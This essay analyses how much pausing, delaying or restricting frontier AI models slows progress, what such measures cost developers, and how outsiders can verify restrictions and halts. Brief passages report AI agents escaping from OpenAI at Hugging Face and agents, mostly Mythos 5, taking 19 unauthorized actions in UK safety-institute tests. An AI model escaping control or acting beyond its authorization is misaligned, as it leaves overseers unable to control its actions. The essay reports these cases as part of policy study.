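Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated an upper limit on the delay without a simulation. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from the point of no return, and research stops completely during a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers even that hopelessly inadequate. Since research does not in fact stop during the waits, the simulation's estimate of 37 days seems more realistic.

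Larger delays require cutting the computing used for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of its computing that a company may use for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at a runaway pace) by a year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What arrives later |
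|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
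| 15% cap on capabilities computing | About a year | Intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap on research compute slows research at once, whereas a waiting period before developers can use new models has more effect later. While AI contributes little to research, using a slightly older model barely slows a developer down. Once AI does most of the work, each week without the newest model sets the developer back much more. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research dramatically should therefore expect a waiting period to slow developers very little, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also observes.

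### How far to trust the delay estimates

The figures for waiting periods of 60 to 90 days assume that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers models that advance the frontier. Under that rule, a company that improved its research tools through many small upgrades, none of which counted as a new frontier model, would lose less time. The figures are also medians of wide distributions.

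The result for pretraining depends on how the AI Futures model represents training. Its usual version multiplies all the computing ever used for training by the current efficiency of algorithms. A new algorithm therefore improves the developer's capability immediately, as if the old models had already been retrained with it. In practice the developer has to use more computing for a new run first, so this simplification probably leads to underestimates of how much gaps in training slow the developer's progress.

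The dates are very sensitive to assumptions about research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and judging their results. A variant of the model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, assumes that AI improves quickly at work that is easy to check but slowly at judging whether a result has real value. It puts top-expert-dominating AI in February 2029. If AI's judgment improves as quickly as its other research skills, the date moves to June 2027. This 20-month difference is four times the largest delay Lifland estimates for a 90-day waiting period.

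The difference between 2 days and 3 is therefore not one to rely on. The ranking is more reliable, because it depends on how much of the research each measure interrupts. Delaying one pretraining run interrupts little of it, while a tight cap on research computing affects nearly all of it.

### Less computing for research

Research on computing shortages gives some idea of how much a longer or broader halt would slow AI progress. In the AI Futures model, modified so that new algorithms help only with later training, a tenfold cut in research computing makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to the computing used for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

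Progress slows tenfold at first and then partly recovers, because better algorithms make the remaining computing more productive. The recovery is larger when good ideas are easier to find, and if they are very hard to find, the slowdown stays close to tenfold. At the median, a developer that made this cut in computing for a year would make about two months' progress, losing ten months. A six-week cut would leave little time to recover, so the developer would lose more than five weeks. Delaying pretraining for six weeks sets a developer back 2 to 3 days.

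Whitfill and colleagues studied a gentler change, in which computing keeps growing but more slowly. They assumed that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the computing spent on experiments, λ is how much that computing helps, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental computing grow in step, halving their growth rate also halves the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability.

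They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows more slowly after about 2028. In that case, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The forecast dates from 2025, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. It assumes that computing, not labor, limits research, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers drive progress by themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration, which is evidence against tying progress so closely to training runs. Tadepalli's argument about research computing is easier to reconcile with METR's finding. The seven-year figure is best read as a warning that small differences in growth rates add up, not as a prediction.

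A short halt need not slow the growth of computing power, since new chips can keep arriving. A long halt could slow it if investors lost interest or the developer canceled orders. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the wait is about half a year for a large purchase of chips and one to two years for a new data center, and that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. A developer that canceled a data center during a six-week halt could therefore lose far more than six weeks.

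### Idle chips and paying customers

A developer that stops research but keeps its chips idle still has to pay for them. Suppose that half of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in third-quarter operating expenses went on computing, and that capabilities research used 64% of the computing, the share in Larsen and Dean's example of a company disclosure. Six weeks of idle research chips would then waste

($17.5 billion ÷ 92) × 0.5 × 0.64 × 42 ≈ $2.6 billion.

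Both shares are assumptions, but figures for OpenAI lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that is an annual figure and the growth continued, six weeks of idle research chips in November 2026 would waste about $2.9 billion.

The $2.6 billion is what the lost research would have cost, and the developer presumably expected the results to be worth at least that much. It is not an extra expense on top of the lost research, since the developer would have paid for the chips anyway.

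The developer can recover some of the money by moving chips to paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of computing to 19%, and the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. If the added chips earned as much as the existing ones, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would take in another $310 million a day. It would almost certainly have to cut prices to find that many buyers. But even if the added chips earned only a quarter as much, the company would collect about $3.3 billion in six weeks, more than the $2.6 billion of waste.

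It is optimistic to expect extra sales to offset the cost of a short halt. Customers can't easily use nearly three times as much AI for six weeks and then go back to their old usage, and a developer may hesitate to sign them up if it wants the chips back. A company that could earn more by selling its research computing would probably be doing so already. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August, it gave most of the freed computing to other models under development. Extra sales are much more likely to offset the cost of a long halt or a permanent cap on research.

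The AI Futures Project suggests making this offset mandatory. During a full pause, companies would have to devote all their computing to outside customers and leave idle whatever they couldn't sell. They would keep earning revenue but could not train frontier models. They could still get ahead by generating training data for later or finding cheaper ways to run their existing models.

Customers would get more computing during a halt but would wait longer for better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this trade-off for a company that wants more computing for safety research. The company can take it from customers, who lose service now, or from capabilities research, which delays every later improvement. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if better models would raise the value of customer services enough. Otherwise, taking it from research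 sacrifices less.

In Gan's baseline case, early safety work paid for by customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best of the tested rules that also slow capabilities research improves on this by at most one percentage point. This is a serious argument against assuming that a safety program must include a halt, but it depends on safety research producing results at roughly the rate the model assumes. If safety researchers need time more than they need chips, slowing capabilities research would help more.

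### Position against rivals

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial", because the gap between American companies is narrow and the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland estimates that the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. The two views are compatible because Amodei was talking about the schedule of one run, and a particular model may come out six weeks late even if the company's research has hardly slowed.

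On Ho and colleagues' scale, the top ten models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other, or a little over four months of progress. A complete six-week stop would set a developer back by about a third of that gap, while losing 2 to 3 days would set it back by about 2% of the gap.

How much ground a company loses by halting also depends on who else halts. If every American company halted together, none would fall behind the others, but China could still catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which it would keep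 if it slowed down.

Neither argument should much reassure a company that stops alone. Its American competitors have plenty of computing power and do their own research, so they would not slow down just because it did. A company therefore loses more by stopping alone than it would in a joint halt, even if it stops the same work for the same time.

### Comparing similar measures

A developer might take a small measure, such as filtering out dangerous biology questions or dropping one RL environment from training. Neither should cost much, though there are no good public figures for either.

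In the revenue example for Anthropic, withholding one new model for six weeks cost about $780 million, or $18.5 million a day. If sales depend on the company's overall level of capability, a six-week delay in pretraining sets that capability back two and a half days and costs about $46 million. If the delayed run leads to a product that launches six weeks late, and nothing else makes up the lost sales, the delay costs the full $780 million, although the loss wouldn't begin until the product would have gone on sale.

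At the heavy end, a developer could stop selling all its models or stop all capabilities research.

| Measure, for six weeks | Money | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one new model | About $780 million in sales | Little, if staff can still use it |
| Delay one pretraining run | $46 million to $780 million in later sales | 2–3 days |
| Stop selling all models | About $7.8 billion in sales | Little at first |
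| Stop all capabilities research | About $2.6 billion of computing wasted, less any extra sales | Six weeks |

The $7.8 billion is six weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In cash terms, stopping all research looks cheaper than stopping all sales, and might even bring in money if customers took the spare chips, but it delays every later product by six weeks. If each new generation of models would have added 10% to revenue, the developer would lose about another $780 million with each one. Withholding a model causes that loss only once, since its successor can still arrive on time.

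A narrow halt can cost less than withholding a product, but mainly because it slows AI development so little. A company that delays a single pretraining run may give up only $46 million, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by just two or three days. A six-week delay would require the company to stop the rest of its capabilities research too, which would cost far more.

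## Which losses and hazards can be reversed

A developer that restricts a model's deployment or halts its development can reverse that decision whenever it likes, by reopening access or restarting the training run. Whether it can recover what the decision lost it, and whether anyone can recall the hazard, are separate questions that often have different answers.

| Response | The decision | The losses | The hazard |
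|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a finished model | The developer can open access at once | Postponed sales may return, but lost customers may not | Outsiders can't use the model, but it still exists inside the company |
| Pause a training run | The developer can resume from a saved copy | Earlier work survives, but the time is gone | The unfinished model stops improving, but older models stay in use |

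### Access, weights and checkpoints

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can end their access immediately, as Anthropic did with two models after the US order of June 2026. Ending access doesn't retrieve what customers have already obtained from the model, such as working malware.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can later delete its own files but not the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, pass on more copies, and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Theft of the weights has the same result, except that the developer may not know who has the model.

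If a developer cancels a release, the model remains inside the company. Staff may use it, thieves may steal it, or the model may act on its own, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. The developer could delete the weights but would still have the data, code and know-how to train the model again.

Halting AI development can prevent a more dangerous model from being built, but it does nothing about models already in use.

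Restarting a paused training run is technically simple. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in training, and the run can continue from the latest one. If the training went wrong, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of work.

Time lost to a delay cannot be recovered. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference (running trained models) to projects such as alignment when it delayed its next pretraining run. It can move them back when the run starts, but they will have missed weeks of work on capabilities. Any progress they make on alignment in the meantime will remain after the restart.

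### Why waiting is worth more before an irreversible step

Economists have a way to value a delay like this. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that standard cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is permanent and more information is on its way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent. The two choices are worth:

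Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the present and the future, 1 means developed, 0 means preserved, θ is what the owner will have learned by the second period, and E is the average over everything θ might turn out to be. An owner who waits can pick the better use once θ is known, which is why the maximum is inside the average. An owner who ignores future learning would instead compare the two averages today:

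Wait, ignoring learning: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The option value is the difference between the two figures for waiting. It is never negative, because an owner who chooses after learning the facts can't do worse on average than one who chooses beforehand. This is true even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

Publishing weights fits this model closely. Suppose a developer can publish now or decide in three months, when tests will have shown whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless, which makes publication worth 10, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, which makes publication cost 60. Publishing early brings an extra 2. (The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.)

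- Publish now: 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 5
- Wait, ignoring the tests: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3
- Wait, then publish only if the model is harmless: 0.9 × 10 = 9

A developer would publish if it forgot about the tests, since 5 is more than 3, but would wait if it remembered them. The option value is 9 − 3 = 6.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar theory for business investment, in which the option value is what a firm gains from being able to postpone. In the example, that is 9 − 5 = 4. Fisher argues that the two measures are equivalent, but they match only if the developer would have waited even without the tests. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning once the owner has decided to preserve the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving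 it. Waiting is the better choice in the example under either measure.

A hosted release changes the calculation because the developer can withdraw the model if the tests go badly. Let h be the harm a dangerous model does before the developer closes access. Releasing now is worth 2 + 9 − 0.1h and waiting is still worth 9, so the developer should release now if h is below 20 and wait if it is above. The ability to close access justifies releasing earlier only if most of the harm would come later. Closing access is little help if the model could give someone a workable pathogen design in its first week.

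A developer can also stop a training run or shelve the result, but it cannot recover the computing already used. Waiting can cause a permanent loss too, because the developer may never regain some of its lead. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, can be irreversible. Suppose that a three-month wait cuts the value of a harmless model from 10 to 9. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the harm h needed to justify it rises from 20 to 29. Here h covers the wasted computing and anything the model does inside the company before someone stops it.

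All of this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting, which Fisher says is the only reason postponing a decision has value. A developer can learn a lot about a finished model by testing it before release, but it is much harder to learn about a model that doesn't exist yet. If only the training run itself would reveal the danger, delaying it just postpones the same risk.

A waiting period partly avoids this problem because the developer can train the model and test it before relying on it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait for each new checkpoint, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, with an exception for safety testing. Training would continue during the wait. Blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let unused algorithms accumulate.

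A delay before training can still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to reduce the danger. In the example, Anthropic's work on security and alignment would reduce h or the 10% chance of danger. This benefit comes from preparation rather than option value, and its size depends on how much the company gets done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

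### Whether a halted developer catches up

Overhang is progress that a developer could make quickly if allowed, because unused chips, ideas or finished models have piled up. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, the developer immediately catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a six-week pause leaves the developer permanently six weeks behind. The actual outcome is probably somewhere in between.

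Suppose a developer stops everything for six weeks, then advances at twice its normal speed until it is back on schedule at the end of week 12. An ability due in week 3 arrives four and a half weeks late, but one due in week 12 or later arrives on time. If the developer instead resumes at its normal speed, every ability due after the stop began arrives six weeks late.

Some people expect AI progress to catch up after a halt, because halting one kind of work rarely stops the others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof expects progress to "snap back" after a temporary cap on training, though not all the way, because chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing each took to develop. The analysis suggests that limits on computing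 alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they are set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. But among innovations that needed significant computing, the requirement doubled every year, so such limits may matter more in future.

People who expect lasting losses emphasize what a developer misses by not training new models. AI Impacts notes that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, generate data and speed up research, and a halted developer loses these benefits.

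Some historical evidence supports this view. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't really start again until 1963, when jet engines became available for cars. Records then fell quickly for two years, but speeds did not quite reach the earlier trend.

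The same study offers several explanations. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind. For example, American scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments was followed by guidelines stricter than the rules before the moratorium. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people. If the banned industry was a major buyer of an input, as AI is of advanced chips, that input also improves more slowly.

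These explanations are convincing for a years-long ban on a whole industry, but much less so for one company that stops for six weeks, since few investors or researchers would leave over that and chipmakers would still have plenty of customers. The historical search covered several hundred graphs, but few of those technologies ever had the right kind of pause, so it is also weaker evidence than it may seem.

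Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which work stops. A delayed pretraining run can use whatever algorithms researchers find in the meantime, which fits Lifland's estimate of only 2 to 3 days lost. If the developer stops all capabilities research, its own staff produce no new ideas to use later. When it resumes, it may have more chips and can copy what rivals have published, but it still has to make up the rest of the missed progress. It seems better to assume that a halt that broad causes a lasting loss.

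### What catching up means for cost and safety

If a developer recovers a share c of the time it lost, a complete stop of d years leaves it behind an otherwise identical rival in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of

G^((1−c)d),

where G is the yearly growth in efficiency, about sixfold on the estimate used earlier. After six weeks the gap is 1.23 with no catching up, 1.11 if the developer recovers half the time, and nothing if it recovers all of it. A developer that catches up quickly loses little ground, but it doesn't delay its later models by much either. It can't fairly describe a halt as both nearly free and a long postponement of danger.

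A pause could even do harm if the developer catches up quickly afterward. In the earlier example, the developer packs 12 weeks of progress into the six weeks after it restarts, so safety researchers have half the usual time to study each new level of ability. felipecalerof argues that a slowdown should therefore continue through the "critical window", the stage when models are close enough to being dangerous that studying them is informative, but are not yet dangerous. A pause that ends before then may leave researchers with less time in that window than if there had been no pause.

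Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained beforehand. If developers lift a limit gradually, or keep it, the rapid catch-up may never happen. They also point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves unused resources that could speed it up later. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a company could switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models ready for use. Unused algorithms carry an additional risk because someone could leak or steal them.

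Rivals also limit what one developer's halt can achieve. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down but stays ahead, from "dropping out of the race". Using an older estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. If efficiency instead improved sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. Both figures assume that the rival's algorithms keep improving at the full rate, which they might not do with so little computing power. A competitor of similar size and ability could overtake the leader within weeks or months, so a company with close rivals can't slow down for long and stay ahead.

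### Reversing a decision in public or in private

Restricting deployment and halting development both become more tempting to reverse over time. A developer that withholds a finished model could start earning money from it right away by releasing it. During a halt, chips and ideas accumulate, so the developer would gain more by restarting. felipecalerof warns that a growing overhang gives companies more reason to break a limit.

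A developer could put a withheld model on general sale within a day, but it would have to tell its customers, so outsiders would know. It could restart a training run just as quickly, or let more of its staff use the withheld model, without telling anyone outside. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Nothing about that pause would have obliged OpenAI to announce when it ended.

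## What outsiders can check

Anyone can test most deployment restrictions by signing up for a paid account. A development halt is much harder to check, because training happens in data centers that the public can't enter, and customers keep their existing products when it stops.

### Testing a restriction

If a developer says it has not released a model, an outsider can open an account, read the list of available models and try to call the model by name through the API. If the developer says only vetted customers may use a model, the outsider can read the terms, apply without the required credentials, and ask organizations that were accepted what they had to show. Withdrawals are even easier to check, because existing customers notice when their software stops working or a weaker model replaces the one they were using.

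A single refusal proves little, because the developer may have been overloaded or may have flagged that one account. If n accounts all fail to get in, the tester can be 95% confident that the share of similar accounts that would succeed is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 14% for 20 accounts and 1% for 300. This only works if the accounts are a fair sample. A tester whose accounts all belong to one university could miss a gap that lets in customers of a cloud reseller.

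Filters take more work to check because they block some requests and allow others. The tester sends forbidden requests, with and without jailbreaks, plus harmless ones that resemble them, and counts the refusals. A specialist firm could check OpenAI's 91.5% refusal figure for Astra this way, and 1,000 requests would give a rate accurate to within about 2 percentage points. But that rate applies only to the attacks the firm tried, and someone else may soon find another, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5.

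Product names can also mislead a tester. Someone who found Mythos 5.1 missing from the public list might conclude that the public couldn't use the model, when Anthropic was selling it as Fable 5.1 with stricter filters. Testing what customers can get a model to do is better than checking which names are on the list.

### Internal use, private access and motive

Customers with an account can see only what the developer sells. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". To improve this, Anthropic proposes three measurements: how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It has published its own figures for all three. Readers can learn far more about internal use from these figures than any customer could find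 out, but they have to trust them until the embedded evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in can check them.

Outsiders can't see private access either. An ordinary applicant gets the same refusal whether the developer has given access to nobody, 50 partners or several hundred. Anthropic announced its partner program for Mythos, but a developer could quietly give a model to a government agency or a favored customer, and test accounts wouldn't reveal it.

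Outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone why a developer is withholding a model. The model might be dangerous or not good enough to sell, the developer might have too few chips to run it, or a government might have ordered the restriction. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026 under US export controls, customers lost the same access as they would have in a voluntary safety withdrawal. The reason affects how long a restriction is likely to last. A company that is short of chips will release the model when it gets more, whether or not the safeguards have improved. The pattern of refusals is sometimes a clue, since a chip shortage wouldn't explain why a model refuses hacking requests but writes other code at length.

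### The Mythos 5.1 testing dispute

Some questions need expert testers with more access than customers get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. TNW reported that in April 2026 AISI found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data about its safeguards, and had changed its defenses in response to what they found.

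The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, although comparable American organizations did get access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic has not publicly given a reason. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist.

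A rule restricting sensitive models to US organizations would not fully explain the decision. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organizations, after a US government review, and AISI still tested it. A few weeks earlier, AISI had also published unflattering results: agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of its 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. There is no public evidence that these results influenced Anthropic.

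Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. TNW notes that this may have been a single decision rather than a policy, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. Newton-Rex's argument applies in either case, because companies can refuse testing as long as it is voluntary.

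Despite the dispute, anybody could still confirm that an ordinary account couldn't use Mythos 5.1. But AISI lost the chance to judge how dangerous the model was and whether its safeguards were good enough before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed those safeguards. AISI could buy access to Fable 5.1 afterward, but it would then be testing the model through the public filters. Outsiders can therefore see that a restriction exists without the company's consent, but they may need that consent to find out whether the restriction is adequate.

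### Signs of a halt

Outsiders looking for a development halt have to rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Whether new models keep arriving | A halted run from a slow or failed one |
| Data-center power use | How much computing a site can do, and perhaps whether it is busy | Training from serving customers |
| Chip purchases | How fast the developer's capacity is growing | Chips for research from chips for customers |
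| Hiring | A lasting change of plans | A short halt from business as usual |
| Staff accounts | Whether a particular run is under way | A full picture from a partial or mistaken one |
| Company statements | What has stopped, why and for how long | A true statement from a false or incomplete one |

A model is released some time after most of its training is finished, and a developer with finished models in reserve can keep releasing them during a halt. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra broadly, 16 days after announcing that its largest RL run was on hold.

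When a developer releases no new model, outsiders also can't easily tell whether it has halted development. Its training run may be slow because hardware keeps breaking down, or may have failed because the model turned out worse than expected and the developer had to start again. Companies rarely publicize failed runs, and one that needed an excuse for a late model might call the delay a safety measure.

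Chip purchases show how much computing capacity developers have, but not how they use it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling, because the newer chips are more powerful. Figures like these come out quarterly, and because developers order chips long in advance, deliveries would continue through a six-week halt.

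Hiring also changes slowly, and job advertisements wouldn't show transfers within a company. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to other work when it delayed its pretraining run.

Staff accounts are more useful, because a large training run involves many people and some of them are openly worried about the pace of progress. Axios reported that OpenAI researchers, including Leo Gao, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If a company with employees like these announced a halt and carried on training, it would run a real risk that one of them would reveal it. However, employees may know only about their own team's work, so one who knows of no secret run can't confirm a halt. Outsiders also often can't confirm anonymous reports.

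The public learned of the main pauses of 2026 from the companies themselves. Altman mentioned OpenAI's first pause weeks before the company's detailed statement of August 18, and OpenAI disclosed a second within about a week of the escape that prompted it (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Anthropic's delay became public on November 30, at the end of the month in which the training run was due to start (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

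Company statements are also the only one of these signs that routinely gives the scope of a halt. OpenAI's August statement distinguished a two-week pause in RL on its latest deployment models from the longer hold on its largest planned run, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Outsiders probably couldn't have worked that out from release dates or chip orders.

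### How far the evidence should shift belief

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. If H is a claim and E is an observation, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

P(H) is how likely the claim seemed before the observation, and P(H | E) is how likely it should seem afterward. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has halted, and then sees six weeks pass without a release. This has a probability of 0.95 if the developer has halted and 0.85 if it hasn't, because most six-week periods pass without a major new model anyway. Belief in the halt should rise to

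(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose that the same person gives a 50% chance to a deployment restriction and finds that the developer consistently refuses unvetted accounts. This has a probability of 0.95 if the restriction is real and 0.02 if it isn't. Belief rises to

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.98.

What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.1 for the silence and 47.5 for the refusals. The difference persists if the outsider starts out more skeptical or more trusting:

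| Belief beforehand | Halt, after six weeks without a release | Restriction, after consistent refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 92% |
| 50% | 53% | 98% |
| 80% | 82% | 99.5% |

Evidence against the two claims also differs in strength. If a new model appeared within the six weeks, belief in a halt would fall from 50% to 25%, since the developer might have finished the model earlier. If some unvetted accounts gained access, belief in the restriction would fall from 50% to about 5%.

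The 0.85 probability of six weeks without a release when there is no halt is arguably too high for Anthropic, which launched something every few weeks in the summer of 2026. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of a halt to 66%. But the 0.95 probability under a halt may also be too high, because a halted developer can still release models it has in reserve. If both figures were 0.5, the silence wouldn't be evidence either way. A longer silence would be more informative. If six months without a release had a probability of 0.95 under a halt and 0.2 otherwise, the probability of a halt would reach 83%, but a six-week halt would have ended months earlier.

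A company's announcement that it has halted development can raise confidence much more than a period without releases. Suppose a developer would announce a halt 90% of the time if it had stopped and 10% of the time if it had not. The announcement raises an observer's belief in the halt from 50% to 90%, and six weeks without a release add only one more percentage point. Nearly all the increase therefore depends on the assumption that the company would lie just 10% of the time, and the release record is a weak test of that assumption.

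### Detecting training from a distance

Large data centers are hard to hide, mainly because they need huge cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Epoch AI's public directory, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites by August 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find more.

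Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), but may miss smaller ones. Developers can also spread training over many small clusters, which makes satellite searches and inspections less effective, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Satellite photographs are good evidence about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

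The outside of a data center changes very little after construction finishes. Analysts can count the cooling fans but can't tell how fast they are turning, so they can estimate how much power a site could use but not how much it is using. Even the capacity estimate is rough, and for Colossus it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

Heat is a better sign of activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says infrared images may show whether a data center is in use, because constantly running chips keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes how the satellite company SatVu photographed the heat from a 700 MW mine at a resolution of 3.5 meters. If a developer switched off an entire site, a satellite like SatVu's would probably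 reveal it.

But a company that has halted development has little reason to switch anything off. Epoch AI notes that the same data centers may be used for experiments, training and serving customers. Chips give off heat during all three. The company could reassign the chips to other models, as OpenAI did in August, or to customers, as Larsen and Dean propose.

A frontier training run may also be small compared with everything else a developer does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size lasting six weeks (3.6 million seconds) needs

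10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.6 × 10^6) ≈ 70,000 chips.

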